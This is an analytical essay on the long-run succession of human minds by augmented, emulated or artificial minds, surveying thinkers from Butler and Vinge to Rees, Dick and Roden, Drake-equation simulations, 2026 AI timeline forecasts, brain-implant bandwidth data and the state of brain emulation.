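# From biological to artificial minds: the long-run succession and the limits of understanding our successors

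## What it means for human minds to be succeeded

In writing about the long-run future, succession means that other kinds of mind take over most thinking and decision-making from unaided human brains. The successors might be people with altered genes or brain implants, computer programs that reproduce how a particular person's brain works, or machines designed from scratch. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

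Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could come about. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it the Singularity, a point at which people must throw away their existing models of the world.

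He also reported that his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place what they couldn't imagine millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future, and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to an age after humans. This is weak evidence about the world, since it records what some novelists could imagine, but it helps explain why the idea of succession so often comes with the idea that nobody can know what follows.

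### The idea before Vinge

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English author Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Writing as Cellarius, he treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He added that humanity is manufacturing its own successors. He expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, treated kindly because the machines would still need people to repair and reproduce them. In the same half-playful tone, he then called for the destruction of every machine.

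Sixty years later the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, an essay on controlling human heredity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits it with setting off speculation about the future of the species, including the physicist J. D. Bernal's short 1929 book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. In Bernal's book, people themselves turn into the successors. After a long ordinary life, a person would have surgeons move the brain into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect it to new senses and limbs. Brains could then link to one another and form compound minds, which would outlive any single member. Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells. Bernal added the idea that humans could become something else gradually, with no single moment of replacement. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about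 an even chance. He thought that most people might stay behind on Earth, possibly in a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one.

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) includes a successor that people design on purpose and then fail to understand. The novel follows a series of human species over some two billion years. One of them, the Third Men, grows a single enormous brain inside a concrete turret forty feet across. The brain soon outstrips its teachers and sends its attendants around the planet on errands whose purpose they cannot grasp.

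The computing pioneer Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of a feedback loop. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

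Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that each step in the loop may demand more intelligence than the one before, because designers tend to find the easiest improvements first. An explosion follows only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it, and does so for long enough. Good's argument shows that there is feedback but not how strong it is, which is an empirical question about the engineering.

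The roboticist Hans Moravec came last before Vinge, with *Mind Children* (1988). He saw human culture as a second inheritance, outside the genes, that now sits partly in libraries and computers. He considered the succession, which he called a "genetic takeover", complete once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. The astronomer Martin Rees and the historian of science Steven Dick have since applied similar thinking to intelligence elsewhere in the universe.

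Predictions of when machines will match or surpass human intelligence have a poor reputation, but some of the predicted dates are still ahead. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which has ended, and Bostrom remarked in 2009 that the expected arrival of the Singularity had been receding by about a year per year. However, Moravec predicted in 1988 that machines would match human performance within forty years, or by 2028, and Vinge's predicted range extends to 2030.

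### Who counts as a descendant

A machine has no human parents, so calling it a successor requires a wider notion of descent than the biological one. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) proposes one that starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the planet-wide network of people and their languages, legal codes, cities, tools and computer systems. An entity belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to the network's operation. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and farm animals all belong, and so does every member of *Homo sapiens*.

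Roden then defines wide descent recursively, much as one might define an ancestor as a parent or the parent of an ancestor. An entity is a wide descendant of humanity if it results from a technically mediated process, and if the cause of that process was either

- some part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a mixture; or
- an earlier wide descendant.

The second clause can apply repeatedly, so the chain can be any length. A child born after gene editing is a wide descendant. So is an AI system designed by another AI system that human engineers built.

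On Roden's account, most wide descendants are not posthuman. His disconnection thesis holds that a wide descendant is posthuman only if technical alteration has taken it out of the Wide Human or it is a wide descendant of something that has already left. An entity leaves by "going feral", which means becoming able to function and replicate outside the human network. Roden judged that the artificial intelligence of 2013 did not qualify, because it depended on people to build and maintain it and on other human artefacts for power. He compares disconnection to a new species budding off, and allows that it might be slow or only partial.

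Roden defines the posthuman this way because he doubts there is a human essence, a set of properties that every human must have and posthumans would lack. He argues that essences play no part in the best scientific explanations of how species, technologies and societies arose. A relation between an entity and a network can define the posthuman without them. The drawback is that this definition leaves open almost everything one might want to know about posthumans, including how clever they are.

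Bostrom instead defines posthumans by ability. In the definition that Roden quotes and criticises, a posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional life) that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. This definition is easier to apply, and it fits the ordinary picture of posthumans as people with greater human capacities. Roden objects that change need not mean an increase in existing capacities. He imagines descendants who share thoughts directly in a rich non-linguistic format and, as a result, lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. They would have lost one central capacity and gained another for which we have no concept, and it is unclear whether that would count as enhancement.

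The two definitions also classify some minds differently. A mind far more capable than any human scientist might run in a data centre and stop within days if human crews left the power stations. It would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's. If minds like this did nearly all the world's thinking, succession would have taken place, but there would still be no posthumans in Roden's sense. There could also be posthumans in his sense without succession, since a small colony of self-copying machines could disconnect and leave human affairs much as they were.

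### Succession among the possible futures

Succession is one of several possible outcomes. Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level, before it fundamentally changes the human condition.

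Posthumanity here means a condition of society, and Bostrom gives it a deliberately rough definition. Any one of these is enough:

- a population above one trillion persons;
- life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed those of today's ablest human by over two standard deviations;
- most people being able, most of the time, to choose almost everything they see, hear and feel;
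- psychological suffering becoming rare;
- any other change of comparable depth.

None of this strictly requires altering human nature. A trillion people with ordinary brains, spread over many worlds, would meet the first condition. Posthumanity in this sense is therefore broader than succession, although most of the routes to it that Bostrom discusses, such as copying human minds into computers, would also bring about succession.

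Succession also overlaps with extinction. Bostrom notes that a species can end by dying out or by changing into something that no longer counts as the same species. *Homo sapiens* would be gone in either case, but he adds that this need not be a disaster if new forms of intelligent life carry on what was valuable in the old one.

His main argument about likelihood is that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow range of development it now occupies, and the higher the combined probability of extinction and posthumanity. Recurrent collapse needs a mechanism strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to wipe out the species, and each cycle brings some chance that the pattern breaks. A plateau at or near the human condition is hard to sustain for a similar reason. If people could develop further but chose not to, that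 choice would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Of the two outcomes outside this range, only extinction is sure to be permanent, because a posthuman society might regress.

This seems right, provided the yearly chance of leaving the band does not shrink towards zero too quickly. But it gives no date for leaving the band and does not settle how the probability divides between dying out and becoming something else. For most readers, that division will matter more than anything else in the scheme.

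### Three claims to keep apart

Vinge made three claims that are easily confused. He claimed that succession will happen, and that the successors will be incomprehensible, especially if they differ from us in kind and not merely in speed. He also doubted that we could judge them. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*, he wrote that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

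Each of these needs its own evidence. Cheaper computing bears on whether machines will come to do most of the thinking. It has little bearing on whether people could follow the machines' reasoning, and even less on whether people could tell a good machine civilisation from a bad one. Roden makes part of this point himself when he says that disconnection implies nothing about how alien posthumans would be. (He does worry that we may owe an evaluation of them that we cannot give, a dilemma he calls the posthuman impasse.)

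In Butler's letter, machines inherit the Earth, but he treats their minds as something he can understand, judge and even approve of. He writes, perhaps wrongly, that they will be calm, free of envy and greed, superior to us in self-control, and kind to their human livestock.

Stapledon's great brain is incomprehensible even before it succeeds the Third Men. At first it ignores politics and they still run their own world, but its attendants already cannot follow what it is doing. A reader can still judge it fairly easily, because it answers its attendants' devotion with cold approval and no gratitude.

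The remaining case, a mind we understand but cannot judge, is harder to picture. Vinge's reason for the claim suggests an example. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, stable minds that can exchange only a little information, and he expected later minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. Suppose two volunteers join their brains, live for a year as one person who explains herself in plain English, and then divide into three. Everyone else carries on as before, so there is no succession, and doctors can account for every step. The doctors might still be unable to say whether the division killed anyone, or which of the three must keep a promise one of the volunteers made before the year began.

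## Why intelligence might leave biology in the long run

The claim that succession will happen has a long-run argument behind it that depends on no particular machine or date. Martin Rees and Steven Dick have given the fullest versions. Neither laid it out formally, but together their reasoning comes to five premises:

1. Machines can do the work that thinking does.
2. Organic brains face limits on size and processing power that machines do not.
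3. Technology can change minds far faster than natural selection can.
4. Technological civilisation will last long enough for the change to take place.
5. Those who can improve intelligence will do so.

If all five premises are true, non-biological minds will eventually do most of the thinking. Premises 1 to 3 are about what is possible, and the evidence for them is fairly good. Premises 4 and 5 are predictions about how civilisations behave, and the evidence for them comes from a single planet.

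### Brains, machines and their limits

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute to John Searle and Colin McGinn the view that only biological evolution can give rise to intelligence, which would defeat the argument at the start. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, assumed the opposite and expected machine intelligence to look more feasible the longer engineers worked on it. In 2003 this was mostly hope. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Someone can still deny that the model understood or felt anything, and that matters a great deal to how welcome such successors would be, but succession only requires that machines can do the work.

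The point about limits comes from Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. He argues that chemistry and metabolism cap the size and processing power of "wet" brains, that we may already be close to the cap, and that silicon computers have no such cap. He expects machines to do vastly more thinking than brains, and to reach insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse. He gives no figures. Fisher and Severini repeat one from Bostrom, who compared transistors with neurons and found the transistors tens of millions of times faster. (Machines do have physical limits of their own.)

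The limits of individual brains do not set a limit on what people can do together. Dick says that the size and structure of the human brain have not changed in 100,000 years, and people built all of civilisation in that time. So Rees gives a reason to think that machines have more room to grow, which is enough for his argument, but no reason to think that human thought was about to stall.

How much more room machines have is uncertain. At a 1992 workshop Vinge described, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believe. If so, Vinge thought, the computers might be ten billion times too weak, and the Singularity might never come. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that machines can do some of the hardest human thinking before anyone settles how much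 a neuron can do.

### How much time there is

Rees (2019), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, estimates that people could use genetic and cyborg technology to redesign their bodies and minds within centuries, whereas Darwinian evolution would need thousands of centuries. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio think inorganic intelligence may overtake humans in only one or two more centuries and might then persist for billions of years.

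They do not explain how they arrived at one or two centuries. The exact number hardly matters to them, because if the future lasts a billion years, an error of a thousand years is only a millionth of it. This makes the argument robust to errors in timing, but it also means that no delay anyone could live to see would count against it.

Dick applied the same reasoning to the whole universe, proposing that we may live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is no longer biological. He estimated that the first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, the oldest civilisations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. Other astronomers' methods gave him ages ranging from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years.

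He then asked how long a technological civilisation lasts. Ours is the only known case, so we know only that one can last about a hundred years, roughly the age of radio. He looked to natural hazards for an upper limit. A comet or asteroid large enough to bring down civilisation may strike about every 300,000 years, and extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. A civilisation that found ways to survive these could last for billions of years.

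Dick's argument requires much less time than that. He relies on predictions about Earth by Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler, and thinks a civilisation that has computers will probably become a mixture of people and machines within a thousand years, and almost certainly postbiological after that. He compares the thousand years that a technological civilisation spends as biological with a billion years as machines, and concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological.

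This ratio holds only if every civilisation survives the transition. Suppose civilisations arise at a steady rate, the biological stage lasts *B* years, the machine stage lasts *T* years, and a fraction *s* of civilisations survive the transition between them. The ratio of machine to biological civilisations is then *s* × *T* / *B*. With Dick's figures and *s* = 1, it is a million to one. If only one civilisation in a thousand survives the transition, it is still a thousand to one. But if one in a hundred survives and the machine stage lasts only ten thousand years, biological civilisations outnumber machine ones ten to one. The result therefore depends mainly on very long machine lifetimes, for which there is no evidence either way.

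Dick's argument about intelligence elsewhere in the universe also can't confirm that intelligence will leave biology on Earth, because he took his figure of a thousand years from predictions about Earth. He shows only what would follow elsewhere if those predictions were right.

Civilisation might also collapse before succession happens. Dick thought such a collapse was unlikely to be final, since even a nuclear war would probably leave part of civilisation able to carry on. Vinge (2007) was more worried. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he described a "Wheel of Time", much like Bostrom's recurrent collapse, and found it much more plausible than a lasting golden age. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst could probably kill everyone. Even so, he thought it reasonable that the species would become something greater within 20,000 or 50,000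 years. On this view, a collapse would only delay succession unless it caused extinction.

### A simulation based on the Drake equation

Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

*R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*p the fraction with planets, and *n*e the average number of potentially habitable planets per star. *f*l is the fraction of those planets where life arises, *f*i the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and *f*c the fraction of those where detectable technology appears. *L* is the number of years the technology lasts.

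De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran two linked versions of the equation, one for biological and one for artificial intelligence. The values of most factors are unknown, so De Visscher drew each at random from a wide range, 100,000 times per run, and counted how often each kind of intelligence appeared. The chance that intelligence evolves on a living planet, for example, ranged from one in a thousand to certainty.

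The two versions differ in only two factors. De Visscher let the chance that an intelligent species learns to communicate across interstellar space range from 1% to 100%. He squared that figure to get the chance that the species builds an artificial intelligence that can do the same, which treats building the machine as a second step with an equal chance of success. In the base case, artificial intelligences last longer, which makes up for the lower chance that they are built. The table gives the chance of each outcome for the Milky Way.

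| Scenario | Median lifetime, biological | Median lifetime, artificial | Biological only | Artificial, with or without biological | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Long-lived biological | 1 million years | 1 million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Long-lived artificial | 1,000 years | 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

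For the visible universe as a whole, the artificial share is above 99.5% in all three scenarios. De Visscher concludes that artificial intelligence is likely to be the prevalent form.

Most of that conclusion comes from a rule for labelling the outcomes. If a galaxy contains any artificial intelligence, De Visscher counts it as dominated by artificial intelligence, however many biological civilisations it also contains. In the scenario with long-lived biological civilisations, these are about a hundred times as numerous as before, yet the artificial share stays at 48%. That figure is the chance that the galaxy holds at least one artificial intelligence, which does not depend on how long biological civilisations last. By number, the two kinds are about equally common in the base case, with medians of 0.46 and 0.68 per galaxy. The figure for the universe is so high because there are so many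 galaxies that nearly every draw includes at least one artificial intelligence somewhere.

De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that artificial intelligences would spread orders of magnitude faster than their makers, because they would send out probes at a good fraction of the speed of light and then fill in the space between them. This may be right, but the simulation does not model it. De Visscher does make the conclusion conditional on artificial intelligence dominating wherever both kinds exist.

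Even when De Visscher made life so rare that about 70% of simulated universes were empty, artificial intelligence appeared in 25% of all the universes and biological intelligence alone in only 5%. The simulation can't be used to predict what will happen on Earth, because the chance that a given species builds artificial intelligence is one of the inputs, with a median of one in a hundred.

### Whether people will always choose more intelligence

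Dick's main assumption, which he calls the Intelligence Principle, is that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He points out that individuals and societies seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage, and that greater intelligence let *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. He adds that a society that passes up the chance to improve intelligence puts itself at risk. Competition could therefore push societies to improve intelligence even if nobody wanted the change.

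The obvious worry is that Dick generalises from one species. He acknowledges that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists even for Earth, and that without one he can only extrapolate current trends. His everyday examples also support less than he needs. Better education, information and technology mostly increase what people know without changing their brains, and people who want to know more may not want to hand over to something that knows more.

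In *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, Miletić (2015) builds on the principle but concedes that an alien culture might reject a postbiological future for religious or philosophical reasons. Miletić offers survival as another motive. Every planet is dangerous in the long run and space is deadly to carbon-based life, so a species that wants to outlast its planet has reason to build thinking machines that can travel. Survival is a good reason to build such machines, but it doesn't require them to replace the people who stay at home.

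Societies might decide to stop the shift away from biology. Dick expects fierce resistance, because replacing the human species would be far more contentious than abortion is in the United States. He also cites the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wants governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections may weaken as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but this assumes that the principle will override them, which is the point in dispute.

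A better reply is that a ban fails if even a few people evade it. Vinge thought that a law against superhuman machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first. Rees expects governments to regulate biotechnology strictly but doubts that they can enforce the rules worldwide. He thinks adventurers may have bases on Mars or the asteroids by 2100. They would be badly adapted to their surroundings and beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they would have both the motive and the freedom to alter themselves. He suggests that they could become a new species within a few centuries, and perhaps later become fully inorganic. A few altered settlers would be enough to break a ban, though they would not amount to succession.

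Fisher and Severini argue instead that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. Governments and companies that doubted it would have more freedom to choose. This seems right for the coming decades, when a few states and firms make most of the decisions. But Bostrom pointed out that restraint would have to hold for tens of thousands of years, and the argument helps less over that span. The Intelligence Principle is therefore more plausible as a claim about the distant future than about this century.

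### The record of long-range forecasts

Forecasters who extend a trend have often been badly wrong. Fisher and Severini recount how the historian Henry Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Sceptics who expect growth to level off in an S-shaped curve have forecast no better. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who holds that growth under competition follows this curve, fitted one to internet adoption in 2005 and expected adoption to settle at around 72%. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92% of Americans were online and the figure was still rising. The forecasts of doom about population by the Club of Rome and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which Rees recalls, also proved wrong.

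Fisher and Severini reduce the disagreement to whether innovations grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. If they do, progress keeps accelerating. If the two grow at the same rate, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks grow faster, it stagnates. They cite economists' estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which favours stagnation. They think people choose between these futures mainly on philosophical grounds.

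This record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates. It is weaker evidence against the predicted direction of change, since Rees and Dick can be right about where things are heading even if everyone is wrong about when. But a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong, so the dated ones deserve a closer look.

### Vinge's dates and the forecasts of 2026

The thirty years Vinge allowed ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in every area. His wider range, from 2005 to 2030, could still prove correct, with about four years left.

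He also described in 2007 what failure would look like. Software engineers would still write software, large automation projects would fail spectacularly, and demand for better hardware would disappear. In late 2026, the opposite seems to be happening, at least for software. According to Telling the Future, Anthropic reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May.

People now argue about whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to set off Good's intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, summarises the dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam replies that AI can still automate only short parts of the research process, and that each improvement yields a smaller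 speed-up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Both sides could be partly right, because progress can accelerate for a while without leading to an intelligence explosion.

Whether Vinge's singularity has already happened depends on the definition. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared that it had arrived, and found two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that others expect superintelligence as soon as 2027. Vinge's own criteria varied. In 1993 he would have counted a person working closely enough with a computer, a standard some mathematicians might now meet. In 2007 he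 required beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which nothing yet does. His predicted range of dates looks much better than it did in 2009, when Bostrom joked about the receding date, but it could still prove too early.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more cautious picture. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked about a commercially available AI system that would

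- outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job; and
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

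The condition matters because it brings the experts' estimated chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 below 50%. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On those numbers, Vinge's upper limit of 2030 looks much too early, at least for a machine that surpasses people at everything.

There is some reason to think the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. It also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered months before the Navier–Stokes result.

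Forecasters' dates for AGI also shift a good deal. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks a set of named forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Because well-informed people can change direction within months, a median date is best read as a summary of current opinion.

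A system that met the institute's definition would not necessarily replace humans as decision-makers. The definition excludes physical work, and a company could use such a system for all its analysis while its directors kept making every decision. If handing over those decisions took several more decades, even the experts' dates for the milestone would be compatible with Rees and Livio's timescale of one or two centuries.

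## Three routes from human brains to other kinds of mind

Succession could happen in three main ways. People could change living brains (augmentation), copy particular brains into computers (emulation), or build minds to a new design (AI). What the successors inherit from us depends on the route. An augmented person would keep the memories of a human childhood and a biological body, while an emulation would keep only the memories. Today's AI systems have neither, although they learn from text that describes both.

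The routes also differ in how far they can go. Roden borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that produces more intelligent minds whenever someone improves it. Ordinary reproduction reliably makes human minds, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers remarked in 2010, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Good's intelligence explosion needs an extendible method.

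### Augmentation

The slowest kind of augmentation is genetic selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs from one couple, reads each embryo's DNA, and scores it by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants associated with traits such as higher test results. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. A few American companies already sell such rankings. The child still has ordinary human needs and learns concepts and values from other people.

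One round of embryo selection gains little. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so ten times as many embryos raise the benefit by only two-thirds. Embryos from one couple also differ less than strangers do, and genetic scores predict only part of the difference. Breeders get much further by selecting again in every generation. The same could in principle be done with humans, but a human generation takes about 25 years, so four rounds would take a century.

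A brain-computer interface works on people who are already alive. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain to pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software called a decoder learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes the best-known implant, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

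In 1993 Vinge thought that a brain-computer link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely, because people learn so flexibly. He thought tapping into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but this would take detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel to the brain's existing ones would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be there while the brain was forming, and proposed trying this on animal embryos.

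More than thirty years later, people with implants have not reached the lower figure. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's earlier record of 10.39. An able-bodied person with a mouse manages 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications. So a paralysed person can now point at things on a screen about as fast as anyone else. Typing through an implant is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that turns attempted finger movements into letters. One participant used it to type 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong.

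It may not be a coincidence that the cursor record is so close to what people achieve with a mouse. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human performance from most of a century and finds that people act, perceive and remember at about 10 bits per second. The method counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard a typist hits the keys, which doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

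Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people manage only about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and about as long to make the moves. If the hands were the bottleneck, the moves should have taken much longer. Zheng and Meister add that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, and nobody has explained why a whole person does no better. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about the same rate, so a telephone would be fast enough.

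Implants can read much more information than this from a brain when the subject isn't trying to communicate. *SONIC* describes a test in which researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep and trained a neural network to identify the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. The implant, made by Paradromics, conveyed over 200 bits per second. The sheep were only listening, and Paradromics cautions that the result can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first human participant had used the implant to speak words she chose herself, including to her grandchildren on the phone.

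| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Typing through an implant, 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Mouse, able-bodied user | 8–10 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 |
| Speech, measured in 17 languages | 39 |
| Vinge's figure for stroke victims | 100 |
| Tones read from a sheep's brain | over 200 |
| Vinge's figure for the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because laboratories use different tasks and count bits differently. Zheng and Meister's list alone ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to up to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a reply on Paradromics's website, Angle puts the ceiling just below 50. A better interface might therefore give a paralysed person a severalfold gain, far short of a millionfold one.

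*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why extra electrodes may not help much beyond that. A word that a decoder finds in someone's brain might be one they want to say, or one they are reading silently, holding back or weighing against others. It counts as something they said only if they chose and confirmed it, which people do slowly. Jiang grants that all existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of thought could still exist. The speedcubing result makes a hundredfold gain look doubtful, but it comes from one kind of task.

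Sending skills in the other direction looks harder. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, her muscle strength and years of correcting her own mistakes, so copying her brain activity into a beginner would give the beginner instructions for somebody else's body. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be transferred this way. Results from artificial vision are also discouraging. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient who had one remained legally blind.

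A person can do more with an output of ten bits per second when the system receiving it is intelligent. Zheng and Meister point out that if a robotic exoskeleton can predict what its wearer wants, a few words are enough to control it. Neuralink is testing an AI agent that a user can set to work by thinking "Hey Neuralink". Most people can instruct an AI agent without surgery, by typing or talking. Someone can give an AI system 600 bits of instructions in a minute and get back work that would have taken them days.

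Vinge called this general approach intelligence amplification. He thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human half of the team. The person also keeps their memories, values and bodily needs, but does a smaller share of the thinking as the machine does more between instructions. When the person only approves results, the machine is already doing most of the thinking, and the augmentation has become a case of the AI route.

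Keeping human values also has drawbacks. Vinge worried that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind made from scratch might be kinder.

### Emulation

An emulation starts from one particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define it as a model that behaves as the brain does because it reproduces the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. Making an emulation takes three steps:

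1. Scanning. Researchers record what they can of the living brain's activity. After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
2. Translation. Modellers write equations for each neuron and connect them as the map shows. They use the recordings to set values that the map leaves out, such as how strongly one neuron affects another.
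3. Running. A computer works through the equations moment by moment. It feeds in signals from a simulated or robotic body and sends commands back to that body.

If all this worked, the emulation would inherit nearly everything from the person, including memories, concepts, values and habits. It would also inherit the brain's dependence on a body, which supplies hormones and signals of hunger and tiredness. Engineers would have to simulate a body or edit out the need for one, and each edit would make the emulation less like the original person.

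Scanning has gone furthest in the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain, and a newer map of a male fly covers both the brain and the nerve cord, with about 166,700 neurons, according to *FPGAFly* (2026). In the mouse, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is 2–3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the female fly's.

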